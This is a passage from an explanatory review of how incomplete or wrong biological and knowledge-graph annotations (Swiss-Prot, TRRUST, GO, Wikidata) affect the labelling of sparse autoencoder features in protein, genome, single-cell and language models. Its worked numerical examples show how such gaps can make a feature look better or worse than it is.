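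The general theme of a result therefore often survives, at least for some years, while the particular terms change. This is less reassuring for feature labelling, because programs often keep only the best-scoring term. More significant terms aren't necessarily an improvement either, since the reanalysis of published lists did not settle whether they add useful information.

All these studies concern gene lists from experiments, not neural network features. But an enrichment test uses only a gene list and a database, so its results for a feature's top genes also depend on the database release. A few new annotations could matter more for features, because Kendiukhov tested the top 20 genes for each, whereas the influenza list had 967.

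### False facts and wrong parent classes

False entries and gaps distort different scores. The earlier feature is active on 190 of 10,000 inputs, including 180 of the 200 true instances of its concept. If the graph wrongly gives the concept's label to a random 1% of the other 9,800 inputs, it adds 98 false labels. Because the concept is rare, these make up a third of all its labels. Precision stays at 0.95, but recall falls from 0.90 to 0.60 and F1 from 0.92 to 0.74, so the feature seems to miss two fifths of the concept's instances.

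Oikarinen and colleagues' Extra Labels Test deliberately corrupts labels in a similar way, but only at random, so it does not measure the effect of a false link in a class hierarchy. A direct experiment would add known false links to a copy of the graph and count how many features change labels.

A false link between classes does more damage than a single false label because it affects everything that inherits through it. In GO, a gene annotated with a term also counts as annotated with all the term's parents. Enrichment programs therefore depend heavily on the ontology's structure, according to *GOMMA* (2011), which describes software for tracking changes in ontologies.

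Suppose a collection of photographs includes 200 of rivers and 300 of harbours, with no overlap. Someone mistakenly enters "harbour" as a subclass of "river", so all 300 harbour photographs also count as river photographs.

| What the feature responds to | F1 of "river" without the false link | F1 of "river" with the false link |
|---|---|---|
| Rivers only | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Rivers and harbours | 0.57 | 1.00 |

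One false link gives the correct label, "river", a low score for the river feature. It also gives "river" a perfect score for the other feature, which responds to waterfronts in general. If the graph has no class for waterfronts, no better label is available for that feature. Checking the photographs' annotations wouldn't reveal the error, because every harbour is correctly annotated as a harbour.

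ECII could lose the right label, because by default it drops any class that also occurs among the negative examples. If a false link makes harbours count as rivers, one harbour among the negative photographs is enough to remove "river" from the search, even for a neuron that responds only to rivers.

Tomczak and colleagues provide some evidence that the hierarchy matters, since the same annotations led to very different results under a different ontology. When they kept the annotations fixed at January 2015 and replaced only the ontology with the 2004 version, the median overlap with the newest results was 0.27. This figure does not isolate the effect of false links, because the 2004 version lacked many later terms as well as later links.

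### Namesakes and other linking errors

A linking error attaches one entity's properties to a text about another. Suppose a feature responds to texts about machine learning, and eight of its top 20 texts are about the computer scientist Michael Jordan. A program that links by name may link all eight to the basketball player. If the graph labels 60 of 10,000 texts as about basketball players, an enrichment test gives eight hits a p-value of about $10^{-13}$.

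The test counts the eight texts as separate pieces of evidence, although they all repeat the same mistake. Counting each entity once would leave a single hit. The player's other properties, such as his team and his role in *Space Jam*, would also appear to fit the feature, but they all come from the same wrong link and so don't independently support the label.

Biologists have a comparable problem with microarrays, chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes. Each chip carries probes, and a file links every probe to a gene. *Re-Annotation Is an Essential Step in Systems Biology Modeling* compared the most significant pathways before and after these links were updated, and found that only two of the top ten stayed the same. After the update, the chip also covered about five times as large a share of each pathway's genes, so corrected errors explain only part of the change.

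Even up-to-date links between probes and genes can disagree. *Comparison of three microarray probe annotation pipelines* compared three programs that link probes to genes, using the same chicken microarray for each. The three agreed on 172 (67%) of the 256 GO terms that were significant under at least one program.

*From SNPs to Pathways* (2026) gives a more recent example. It linked 204 DNA variants associated with colorectal cancer to genes, using three programs, each with two gene catalogues, RefSeq and Ensembl. With RefSeq, the cadherin signalling pathway was significant for two of the programs but not the third. With Ensembl, it was not significant for any single program. The TGF-beta signalling pathway was significant with every program and both catalogues, so its connection with the variants is less likely to be a product of the linking method.

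## When have unexplained features revealed gaps in the reference?

Researchers can also use features to find gaps. If a feature tracks a concept closely, its activations outside the recorded instances may point to missing ones. The best-documented examples come from protein models, because several large databases describe the same proteins and an entry missing from one may be present in another. Simon and Zou describe three such cases in InterPLM, their study of ESM-2.

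### How Simon and Zou decided that a feature matched

They drew 50,000 proteins at random from the shorter entries in Swiss-Prot and split them into two halves. They kept only concepts that occurred in more than 10 separate regions of proteins, or in more than 1,500 amino acids, in the first half. A feature matched a concept only if its F1 was above 0.5 in both halves. Requiring a match in both halves guards against chance fits like those a decision tree can find among 40 painters.

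The preprint gives a maximum of 2,548 matched features in a layer. *From conservation scores to language models* (Bulloni, Vescio and colleagues, 2026) cites the later journal version for a figure of 2,309, with the same 46 neurons and 143 concepts. The difference is too small to change the comparison between features and neurons.

In the control with shuffled weights, no feature matched any of the biological concepts. Simon and Zou tried only 6 training settings per layer for the control, compared with 20 for the real network, but that is unlikely to explain a difference between zero matches and thousands. The control is therefore evidence that the matched features reflect something ESM-2 learned. But the shuffled network also produced thousands of features without a match, so the control does not show the same for ESM-2's unmatched features, and the lack of a label is not in itself a sign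 of undiscovered biology.

Simon and Zou count recall per domain (a distinct functional or structural unit of a protein) but precision per amino acid, as in the tyrosine recombinase example. This corrects for annotations that are broader than the feature, but not for missing annotations. Suppose a feature is active on two amino acids in each of 100 domains. If Swiss-Prot recorded only 80 of the domains, recall would still be 1, but precision would fall to 0.80 and F1 to 0.89.

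The correction also means that features with different meanings can share a label. Three features in one group are active on different parts of the protein kinase binding site, such as a helix and sheet just before the catalytic loop. Three others all match the "TBDR beta-barrel" concept, a barrel-shaped structure in a family of bacterial receptors, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Only the feature that scored 0.998 is specific to those receptors. The other two respond to beta barrels in general, which are not among the matched concepts. This vocabulary gap made their label too narrow, whereas the label "city" in the earlier example was too broad for a feature for capitals.

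### Why most features had no label

Swiss-Prot concepts labelled under 20% of features across layers. The 2,548 matches in the best layer would be 25% of its features, so the lower figure is presumably an average. (The methods section also describes counting pairs of features and concepts, in which case a feature with two matching concepts would count twice.)

Missing instances alone are unlikely to explain why four fifths of the features have no label. If the gaps are random, a feature that tracks a concept perfectly passes the 0.5 threshold unless Swiss-Prot records less than a third of the concept's instances. For gaps alone to explain the missing labels, Swiss-Prot would have to be that incomplete for most of the concepts involved.

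A limited vocabulary is a more plausible explanation, and the study's design caused part of the limit. Simon and Zou left several kinds of Swiss-Prot annotation out of the scoring, including DNA-binding regions, repeats, regions that cross a cell membrane, protein families and enzyme classes. A feature that responded to exactly the DNA-binding regions would have had no exact match, even though Swiss-Prot records those regions.

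Other concepts are missing from Swiss-Prot itself. Feature 8386 is active on a hexapeptide beta helix, a structure that occurs in proteins with many different functions and has no Swiss-Prot annotation. Specialised databases can also be small. The Eukaryotic Linear Motif database held only about 350 curated motifs as of 2025, according to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*. Identifying a motif by experiment is slow because researchers must locate regions with the same function before aligning them. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) tests a different set of labels on the same small version of ESM-2, to see whether some features correspond to local geometric structure.

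A larger set of concepts doesn't guarantee that most features get a label. *RumiFold* (2026) describes a language model trained to predict protein structures and reason about what proteins do. It compares the model's features with 562 concepts for individual amino acids and 8,714 for whole proteins, about twenty times as many concepts as Simon and Zou used. Of the active features, 13.7% received a label, compared with 1.1% for an SAE with an untrained dictionary. The 13.7% isn't directly comparable with Simon and Zou's figure because the labelling rules differ.

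*RumiFold* treats its label scores as lower bounds because a missing Swiss-Prot annotation counts as a negative. This is right if the gaps are random, but if Swiss-Prot annotates some groups of proteins more thoroughly than others, a score can also be too high, as with the label "married" for famous painters.

Also, a small model may not represent some concepts at all, and adding to Swiss-Prot would not produce features for them. Simon and Zou studied the 8-million-parameter version of ESM-2, whereas *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extends the method to a 3-billion-parameter version.

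*RumiFold* compares the same 69 active-site concepts with a model's features before and after the model is trained on the Gene Ontology. Active sites are the amino acids that take part directly in a protein's chemical reaction. Before this training, 13 of the concepts had their own feature, and afterward 19 did. Gaps in Swiss-Prot cannot explain the increase, so the cause must be the model or the SAE trained on it.

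### Descriptions written by a language model

Simon and Zou used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general language model, to describe features without a Swiss-Prot label. They selected 1,200 features at random and, for each one, gave Claude the Swiss-Prot records of about 40 proteins and how strongly each protein activated the feature. Claude wrote a description of the feature, then used it to predict the feature's highest activation in other proteins from their Swiss-Prot records alone.

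The median correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.72. Claude's accuracy correlated only weakly (0.11) with how well the feature fitted a Swiss-Prot concept. Simon and Zou conclude that descriptions can work for features that the annotations do not categorise. The result fits the idea that many unlabelled features have a consistent meaning and that the list of concepts was too short.

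However, these descriptions still depend on Swiss-Prot. Claude used its records, including text fields and protein families that the F1 scoring had left out, both to write the descriptions and to test them. The test also concerns whole proteins, so a description could do well if it names the right family of enzymes but is wrong about which amino acids matter. Simon and Zou excluded features that strongly activated on fewer than 20 proteins, so the result may not hold for rare features.

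*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) extends this approach to every feature of an SAE trained on ESM C, a newer protein model. The language model GPT-5 described all 16,384 features, which fall into 14 categories. The largest are structural motifs, with 3,096 features, and ligand-binding sites, with 2,984. A language model can write a description for any set of proteins, so having one for every feature is not evidence that the descriptions are correct.

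### Apparent false positives that were missing annotations

Simon and Zou found missing annotations by looking at features that already matched a concept well or had a clear description. When such a feature was strongly active on a protein without the expected annotation, they checked whether the protein resembled the annotated ones and whether other databases had the annotation missing from Swiss-Prot.

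| Feature | Where it is active | What Swiss-Prot lacks | Outside support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 939 | One amino acid in the Nudix box, a short metal-binding pattern in certain enzymes | The Nudix motif in one protein | InterPro lists a Nudix motif in that protein |
| 436 | A stretch of about 80 amino acids in serine proteases, which cut other proteins | The peptidase S1 domain in one example protein | InterPro lists the domain in that protein |
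| 9046 | Amino acids near the sugar-binding site of bacterial glycosyltransferases, which attach sugars to other molecules | Binding sites for a sugar compound and for magnesium | None for the proposed sites |

Feature 939 is the clearest case. Of the proteins that strongly activated it, only one lacked the Nudix annotation, and in that protein the region around the position where the feature activated closely resembled the annotated motifs. InterPro, a database that classifies proteins by their sequences, lists a Nudix motif somewhere in the protein, but the only evidence for its exact position is the resemblance.

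InterPro's support is also less independent than experimental evidence would be, because InterPro and ESM-2 both work from protein sequences. Their agreement is good evidence that a sequence pattern is present, but only a laboratory test would show that the protein does what the pattern suggests.

The glycosyltransferase case is a prediction. Most of the proteins that activate the feature (numbered 9047 in some places in the preprint) have text in their records indicating the right kind of enzyme, but no annotated binding sites. One protein does have annotated sites, each next to a position where the feature is active, and Simon and Zou used it to propose sites in the others. They say these proposals need further validation.

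A clean feature is not enough to establish that an unlabelled activation is a gap. If $c$ is coverage, $q$ is the share of the feature's activations that are true instances, and the gaps are random, then the share of unlabelled activations that are true instances is

$$\frac{(1-c)\,q}{1-cq}$$

A feature with a measured precision of 0.90 could have $q = 1$ and $c = 0.90$, so every unlabelled activation is a gap in the database. It could also have $q = 0.90$ and $c = 1$, so they are all false positives. If both are 0.95, the measured precision is still about 0.90, and about half of the unlabelled activations are gaps.

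One feature in *ESMC SAE Features*, a public table of the ESM C features and their descriptions, shows how such errors could arise. It is active mainly on the Nudix box but also on similar acidic motifs that bind magnesium. If it were active on a protein without a Nudix annotation, the protein might contain one of these similar motifs instead of a Nudix box. This does not cast doubt on the case of feature 939, which comes from another model and is supported by InterPro, but each new candidate needs its own check.

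Simon and Zou write in their discussion that false positives "often" indicate missing annotations, but their three cases are selected examples. The preprint does not report how many unlabelled activations they examined or how many of these were real false positives, so we cannot calculate a rate of missing annotations from it. Estimating one would require checking a random sample.

### From single examples to hundreds

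In a follow-up study, *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025) automated the search. They compared features with more than 20 annotation sources. Their program also aligns the protein structures around the places where a feature is active and measures how similar they are. A protein that shares the structure but lacks the corresponding label may be missing an annotation.

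The program identified at least 491 missing annotations in CATH, a database that classifies protein domains by structure. That is many more than three examples, and structure is a useful check because it does not depend on anyone having annotated the protein. These are proposed corrections, however, and calculating a rate would require dividing the number of confirmed gaps by the number of unlabelled activations examined.

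Silberg and colleagues also tested features on unannotated metagenomic proteins, whose sequences come from DNA collected in the environment. Of the 10,240 features, 615 (6%) were active on consistently similar structures in these proteins. They used those features to match at least 8,077 metagenomic proteins to previously characterised ones. The other 94% of features may still be meaningful, since a feature could track a chemical property or a sequence pattern that has no fixed shape.

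*CATHe* reports a validation rate for the same database, although it used a protein model's activations as a whole rather than individual features. Its classifier proposed CATH labels for 4.62 million domains that had an annotation in another database, Pfam, but none in CATH, with an expected error rate below 0.5%. For a subset of human domains, *CATHe* compared predicted structures with those of the proposed CATH groups, and 90.86% of the labels passed. Some of the remaining 9% or so may still be correct, because a structural comparison can miss a distant relationship. Still, the gap between 0.5% and 9% is a reason to check proposed annotations against a second kind of evidence instead of relying on the classifier's confidence.

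### Other protein and genome models

Several other studies found features that existing knowledge did not fully explain, but their results are mostly hypotheses and not confirmed gaps.

The InterProt project also trained SAEs on ESM-2. Its paper, *Interpreting features in protein language models using sparse autoencoders* (2025), found that many features activate strongly only on particular protein families. Some features helped predict a protein's properties but had no known functional association, and the researchers suggested that these might reflect unknown mechanisms. Such a feature could also be a proxy for the protein's family, so predictive power alone does not confirm a new mechanism.

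*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* looked for features linked to melting temperature, the temperature at which nanobodies (small antibody fragments) lose their structure. Features associated with high melting temperatures were active on disulfide bonds and other parts already known to stabilise nanobodies, but also on amino acids that nobody had characterised as stabilising. The paper describes these amino acids as candidates, and the interpretation relied heavily on manual analysis by experts. Replacing the amino acids and measuring whether the melting temperature falls would test this directly.

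MIT News reports that in a 2025 study, Gujral and colleagues asked Claude to compare features with existing records of each protein's known function, family or location in the cell, and then to describe the features in plain English. This method can show that a feature fits known biology, but it can't by itself show a gap in the records, because the descriptions are based on those records.

The best-known example in genomics is feature 19746 of Evo 2, a language model trained on DNA. Evo 2's developers associated it with prophages, viral genomes inserted into a bacterium's DNA. Databases do not record every prophage, so the feature's activity outside annotated regions might reveal unrecorded ones.

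*LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, tested the feature on all the genomes in its test set. In some genomes the feature was active almost exclusively in the prophage regions. In others it was noisy throughout, or active at scattered places unrelated to prophages. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.636 with the known regions, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations. The feature is useful but makes real errors, so an activation outside an annotated prophage cannot count as a discovery without other evidence, such as recognisable viral genes nearby.

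### When unannotated proteins turned out not to be new

The opposite approach is to start with unannotated proteins and ask how many are really unknown. Lindsey's *Phages, protein language models, and the art of not fooling yourself* reports such a test on about 600 proteins from phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The report comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company whose research software ran the experiments and drafted the text under the authors' direction and review. Like *CATHe*, the test used whole activation patterns, here from ESM-2, rather than SAE features.

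About 90 of the proteins had activation patterns far from those of any protein with a known function. They formed 31 small clusters, as undiscovered protein families might. However, a search of sequence databases found near-identical matches for 94% of the 600 proteins. Only 32 had no relative at all, and just 7 of those were among the 90 with unusual activations, so unusual activations were almost useless for identifying proteins with new sequences.

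A near-identical match also rarely supplied the missing function. In 82% of cases, the matching entry was "uncharacterized" or "hypothetical". Only about 10% of the matches, some 55 proteins, had a specific function that the original phage database lacked. Half of these gaps arose because the match was a gene from a bacterium or other host, which a phage database does not cover. 55% of the matching entries were newer than the database, and some gaps had both causes. One supposedly unknown protein was identical to FlhD, a well-studied protein from the bacterium *E. coli* that regulates the growth of its flagella.

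For feature labelling, this distinction matters more than the small number of recovered functions. A newer or broader database could supply a label for a feature that responds to FlhD. But if a feature responds mainly to proteins that no one has characterised, only new experiments can establish what those proteins do.

Lindsey then predicted the structures of the 32 proteins without sequence relatives, and none qualified as a new fold. Six resembled known structures. One of these six matched a family of DNA-cutting enzymes, despite sharing only about 18% of its sequence with the match. Four were too short to form a domain, and the other 22 had weak or uncertain predicted structures.

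## When does a mismatch with the graph show a failure of the model?

A feature may match nothing in the graph because the model never learned the concept. Kendiukhov, for example, compared the features of Geneformer and scGPT, two models of gene activity, with five databases. He argues that the models have learned which genes tend to be active together, but very little about which genes control which. Part of his evidence is a poor match with a database of gene control that he acknowledges is incomplete, so his argument depends on whether gaps in that database could have produced the same result.

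### Features that no database describes

Kendiukhov trained one SAE for each of Geneformer's 18 layers and scGPT's 12. More of Geneformer's features had a label (52.4%, compared with 31.0% for scGPT). The databases and the procedure were the same for both models, but the cells differed. The top genes of Geneformer's features came from K562 cells, a laboratory line of leukaemia cells, while those of scGPT's features came from immune, kidney and lung cells. The databases may describe the genes of dividing cancer cells more fully, which could explain the gap without any difference between the models. Kendiukhov suggests that the cause may be how scGPT encodes gene activity, but establishing that would require comparing the models on the same cells.

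He also ran two tests on the unlabelled features of four Geneformer layers. In one, he grouped them by the overlap between their top 20 genes, and only 2–3% formed clusters of their own, including one for ribosomal proteins. In the other, he looked at modules, which are groups of features that tend to be active together, and found that 95–98.5% of the unlabelled features shared a module with labelled ones.

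Kendiukhov calls his own module result weak. Each layer has only 6 to 12 modules, which together contain at least 96% of its features, so almost any feature would share a module with a labelled one. Features may also be active together for statistical rather than biological reasons, and he did not check the unlabelled ones against experiments. He concludes only that most of the unlabelled features are not random noise, but the module result can't support even that if nearly every feature would share a module with a labelled one anyway.

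The few features outside all modules are more informative. His published counts imply that the four layers contain 274 of them, of which 236 (86%) have no label, compared with 47% of all features. Unlabelled features are therefore more likely to be isolated from the rest of the network's features. But these 236 are under 3% of the unlabelled features, so the association reveals little about the others.

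A feature without a label can still play a large part in the model's computation. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) set each of 4,065 features in one Geneformer layer to zero in turn and measured how features in later layers changed. Eight of the 20 features with the most downstream effects had no label. This is close to the overall rate, although he presents it as a sharp contrast. Of all the features he tested, 46% had no label, so a random 20 would include about nine. A missing label is therefore no guide to how much the model uses a feature.

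Some features are correctly left unlabeled. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, a separate study of three models including Geneformer and scGPT, found features for technical signals as well as biological ones. For example, a database of biological functions should have no entry for a feature that responds to how a laboratory processed its samples.

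The share of features that get a label also depends on how the features are found. *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* reports that about 64% of SAE features from the model AIDO.Cell had a significant Gene Ontology label, compared with about 34% for the model's raw activations. The model and the ontology were the same in both cases, so neither can explain the difference. A researcher who had looked only at the raw activations could easily have blamed the model or the ontology for the low share of labels.

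### The test on 48 transcription factors

Transcription factors are proteins that raise or lower the activity of other genes, called their targets. Kendiukhov used TRRUST, a database of transcription factors and their known targets, to test whether Geneformer's features reflect this kind of control.

The test used existing experiments with CRISPRi, which reduces the activity of one chosen gene. He selected 100 of these knockdowns in K562 cells, 48 of them of transcription factors listed in TRRUST. For each knockdown, he ran 20 of the altered cells through Geneformer and identified the layer-11 features whose activity differed from that in unaltered cells. If one of these features represents what a transcription factor controls, the factor's targets should be unusually common among the feature's top genes. He checked this with the same kind of enrichment test he used for labelling.

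Of the 100 knockdowns, 92 changed at least one Geneformer feature, and the average number of changed features was 2.54. But only 3 of the 48 transcription factor knockdowns (6.2%) changed a feature enriched for that factor's recorded targets. Kendiukhov had set 30% as the criterion for success.

One possible cause was that the SAE had been trained on data from only one type of cell. He therefore trained new SAEs on an equal mixture of data from K562 cells and from immune, kidney and lung cells, and repeated the test.

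| Cells used to train the SAE | Layer | Factors that passed |
|---|---|---|
| K562 only | 11 | 3 of 48 |
| K562 and other tissues | 0 | 0 of 48 |
| K562 and other tissues | 5 | 4 of 48 |
| K562 and other tissues | 11 | 5 of 48 |
| K562 and other tissues | 17 | 1 of 48 |

Three factors passed with the first layer-11 SAE, and five different ones passed with the second. The increase from three to five is no more surprising than getting five heads in eight coin tosses. Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer's representations rather than in the SAEs or their training data.

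The few passes may be due to chance. With 48 factors and about 2.5 changed features for each, the test involves roughly 120 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, up to six would pass even if no feature was related to gene control. Kendiukhov mentions a correction for multiple comparisons when he describes how he found the changed features, but not when he describes the comparison with TRRUST. If he made no correction there, the results are compatible with no real matches.

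### What the retraining leaves open

The retraining changed the cells the SAE learned from, while the model, the SAE's design and the lists of targets stayed the same. If gaps in TRRUST caused the first failures, they would cause the same failures with any new SAE. Kendiukhov lists as a limitation that TRRUST captures only a fraction of the true relationships, but he does not estimate how this affects the result.

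Suppose a transcription factor has 200 true targets among 10,000 genes, and knocking it down changes a feature whose top 20 genes are all true targets. This would be strong evidence that the model represents what the factor controls. But if TRRUST recorded only 10 of the 200 targets, an average of one would be among the feature's top 20 genes. The feature would need two to remain significant after correction for 120 comparisons, which would happen only about 26% of the time. If TRRUST recorded 50 of the targets, the feature would need three and would pass about 92% of the time.

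So the number of passes means little without an estimate of TRRUST's coverage. Suppose every factor were like the one with 10 recorded targets, and Geneformer had a perfect feature for 19 of the 48 factors (40%). We would then expect about five passes, even though 40% is above Kendiukhov's criterion for success. This example illustrates how many features the test could miss because the list is incomplete. It does not estimate how many factors Geneformer has features for, since some or all of the passes may be due to chance.

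Correct entries can also be misleading for these cells, because a transcription factor may control a gene in one tissue but not in another. If TRRUST lists a target based on work on liver cells, that gene may not respond in K562 cells, and a feature that correctly excluded it would have one fewer match with the graph.

The mismatch could also come from a flaw in the SAE that new training data would not fix. *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* (Schuster, 2024) tested SAEs on simulated gene activity with known causes. In the simulation, hidden "programs" affected the observed gene counts through intermediate variables. SAE features recovered the counts and the variables that directly affected them almost perfectly, but no single feature directly represented a program. Of the three SAE designs compared, TopK, which Kendiukhov used, had the worst trade-off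 between recovering variables and avoiding redundant features.

These simulations used small autoencoders, so they do not show that the same happened in Geneformer. The more distant causes were harder to recover even from the simulated models' full activations, so the SAEs were not the only source of difficulty. But a transcription factor's control over its targets could resemble one of these distant causes. Its effect might be spread over several features, none of which would pass a test that examines features one at a time.

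Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, set SAE features to zero, recorded which later features changed, and checked whether each zeroed feature shared a database label with each feature that changed. With SAEs trained only on K562 cells, 52.9% of these pairs shared a label. With the mixed-tissue SAEs, 68.8% did, although the model and the input cells were the same. An SAE's training data can therefore considerably affect how well its features fit the databases, even though they made little difference to the test with TRRUST.

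Both percentages leave out pairs in which either feature has no label. This open-world reading has a large effect. For the K562 SAEs, 16,507 of 31,176 fully labelled pairs (53%) shared a label. If the remaining pairs counted as failures, the share would be 16,507 of 52,116, or 32%.

### Evidence that does not depend on TRRUST

Tests that use the knockdown experiments themselves as the reference give better support for Kendiukhov's conclusion. These experiments measure how other genes respond when one gene is knocked down, so the tests don't depend on whether a curator has recorded a target.

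In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) did this for attention, the part of a model that determines how much its representation of one gene draws on each of the others. If attention reflects control, the attention between a knocked-down gene and another gene should help predict whether the other gene responds. The next table gives the area under the ROC curve for several predictors, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The figure for variance comes from 151 knockdowns and the others from 280.

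| Predictor | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|
| Attention in Geneformer (layer 13) | 0.704 |
| Correlation between the two genes' activity | 0.703 |
| Variance of the responding gene's activity | 0.881 |
| Three properties of the responding gene combined | 0.895 |
| The same three properties plus attention | 0.895 |

The variance of a gene's activity predicts its response to a knockdown much better than attention does, although the variance contains no information about which gene was knocked down. Some genes respond to many knockdowns, and a model can predict these responses without information about which genes control which. In a test on 559,720 gene pairs, attention did not improve the predictions once the three gene properties were included.

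Gaps in TRRUST cannot explain this result because the test did not use TRRUST. However, a gene may respond to a knockdown indirectly, through other genes, so the measured responses may include indirect targets as well as direct ones. Kendiukhov also points out that attention is only one component of the model, and that he had no decisive positive control, meaning a realistic case in which the procedure was known to recover true regulation between genes. Without one, a negative result could be due to a failure of the procedure instead of the model.

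Some of the same study's results are harder to explain if the model has no regulatory knowledge. Attention in layer 15 of Geneformer matched TRRUST with an area under the curve of 0.75. It is unclear how much of this match only reflects how active the genes are. After adjusting for gene activity, one analysis found that 97% of the TRRUST signal remained, while another, on K562 cells, found that attention lost about 76% of its signal.

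Kendiukhov also repeated the comparison using only the 58% of TRRUST entries that state whether the factor activates or represses its target, since these require direct experimental evidence. The area, averaged across factors, hardly changed, from 0.692 to 0.682. This suggests that false entries had little effect on the result. The repeated comparison does not test the effect of missing entries, because the subset lacks everything missing from TRRUST as well as the entries that were removed.

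The circuit-tracing study also compares its results with CRISPRi measurements, this time using SAE features. Kendiukhov reports that the direction of the effects on genes was right 56.4% of the time, while guessing would presumably be right about half the time. He interprets this as further evidence that the model has learned which genes are active together rather than which genes control others.

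These results make it fairly plausible that Geneformer has learned little about gene control, and they are better evidence than the result of 3 out of 48 factors. But they come from one researcher, and most involve the same cell line. No one appears to have repeated the 48-factor test with a fuller list of targets. It would also be useful to test a model trained on knockdown experiments, which Kendiukhov recommends to teach models about gene control. If its features passed the test with the same cells, the same kind of SAE and the same TRRUST lists, gaps in TRRUST could not explain why Geneformer's features failed.

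### Why gaps matter less for the positive result

The atlas also contains a positive finding that depends on incomplete databases. Kendiukhov set 50 well-labelled features from layer 11 of Geneformer to zero, one at a time. This tended to change the model's output more for genes in the feature's labelled category than for all other genes. The median ratio of the two changes was 2.36, and the ratio was above 10 for 12% of the features.

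Genes that belong to the category but are missing from the database count as "other" genes in this ratio. Suppose a cell has 2,000 genes, 100 of them truly belong to the category, and setting the feature to zero affects those 100 equally and no others. With complete records, the change for other genes would be zero and the ratio infinite. If the database recorded only half of the 100, the missing 50 would be among the 1,950 "other" genes, and the ratio would be 39. With the same records missing, a less specific feature with a true ratio of 10 would have a measured ratio of 8.1.

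Random gaps therefore make a feature look less specific than it is, so they cannot have produced the high ratios. They also make it harder for transcription factors to pass the TRRUST test, which could explain the low number of passes. This makes the positive result more secure than the negative one, even though both depend on incomplete databases.

The same experiment on scGPT gave a median ratio of 0.98. The original gene activity values had not been saved, so Kendiukhov had to give every gene a value of 1. He attributes the low ratio to this substitution and does not treat it as evidence that the model's features have no specific effects.

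### Using Wikidata to decide what a language model knows

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used a knowledge graph at an earlier stage. They wanted to find features that indicate whether a language model recognises a person or thing, so they first checked the model's answers against Wikidata to determine which entities it knew about.

Ferrando and colleagues collected 34,734 basketball players, films, cities and songs, and some of their Wikidata attributes, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They then prompted two versions of Google's Gemma 2 to supply each attribute. An entity counted as "known" if the model got at least two attributes right, and as "unknown" if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the rest. They acknowledge that this method mislabels some entities, because a model may guess correctly about an entity it hasn't learned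 about, or get these attributes wrong when it has learned other facts about the entity.

Missing records can cause further errors. The rule requires two correct answers to count an entity as known, so an entity with only one of the attributes recorded in Wikidata can never qualify. The next table shows how the number of recorded attributes affects the result for equally familiar entities, assuming that the model has an independent 50% chance of getting each attribute right.

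| Attributes in Wikidata | Known | Discarded | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 50% | 38% | 13% |
| 6 | 89% | 9% | 2% |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row. If Wikidata has fuller entries for famous films than for obscure ones, the sorting will exaggerate the difference in the model's knowledge of the two groups.

An answer can also be right but absent from Wikidata. If a player has belonged to six teams and Wikidata lists only three, naming one of the others would count as an error. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of correctly answering each of three questions about an entity. With complete records, 90% of such entities would count as known and fewer than 1% as unknown. If Wikidata lacked half of the correct answers, only 35% would count as known and 22% as unknown. Ferrando and colleagues allowed inexact matches between the answers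 and Wikidata, which helps with spelling but not with missing values.

The next step was to find features that are active for one group and not the other. The score for a "known" feature is the share of known entities that activate it minus the share of unknown entities that do. If a share $a$ of the entities sorted as known are really unknown, a share $b$ of those sorted as unknown are really known, and these errors are random, then

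$$\text{measured score} = (1 - a - b) \times \text{true score}$$

For a given type of entity, random sorting errors thus shrink every feature's score by the same factor, so they do not change which feature comes first. However, Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that work for all four types, so they ranked each feature by its lowest score among the types. If Wikidata's records are much worse for songs than for films, the ranking may depend mostly on the scores for songs.

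Errors related to fame are a more serious problem, because they could favour a feature that responds to famous names over one that responds to what the model can recall. These features are already hard to separate, since a model can usually recall more about famous people. Uneven records in the graph would also make a fame feature look like a better indicator of what the model can recall than it is.

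Ferrando and colleagues also have evidence that does not depend on Wikidata's coverage. They tested the selected features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, the "unknown" features were active more often on these songs, and the "known" features less often. When they artificially increased the "unknown" feature in the smaller Gemma 2 model, it refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar entities. The effect was weaker in the larger version and in Meta's Llama 3.1. Neither test rules out that the features track fame, but together they show that the features detect something about unfamiliar names that affects the model's behaviour, which an accident of Wikidata's records could not explain.

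Gaps in Wikidata may also have made a feature look weaker than it is in a related result. Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that indicate whether an answer will be wrong, and the best one separated right from wrong answers with an area under the ROC curve of 0.732. If 20% of the answers marked wrong were right but unrecorded, and the feature responded to them as it does to other right answers, the true area would be 0.79. Checking a random sample of the answers marked wrong against other sources would show how much the gaps lowered the score.

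## Which tests separate a gap in the graph from a failure of the model or the method?

A match score cannot distinguish a good feature with missing labels from a poor feature with complete labels. In the 10,000-input example, the feature was active on 190 inputs. At 50% coverage, the graph labels 100 inputs with the concept, and the feature is active on 90 of them. The same counts could also come from a poor feature and a graph with complete labels.

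| | Incomplete graph | Poor feature |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that activate the feature | 190 | 190 |
| Labelled inputs | 100 | 100 |
| Labelled inputs that activate the feature | 90 | 90 |
| True instances of the concept | 200 | 100 |
| True instances that activate the feature | 180 | 90 |
| True precision | 0.95 | 0.47 |

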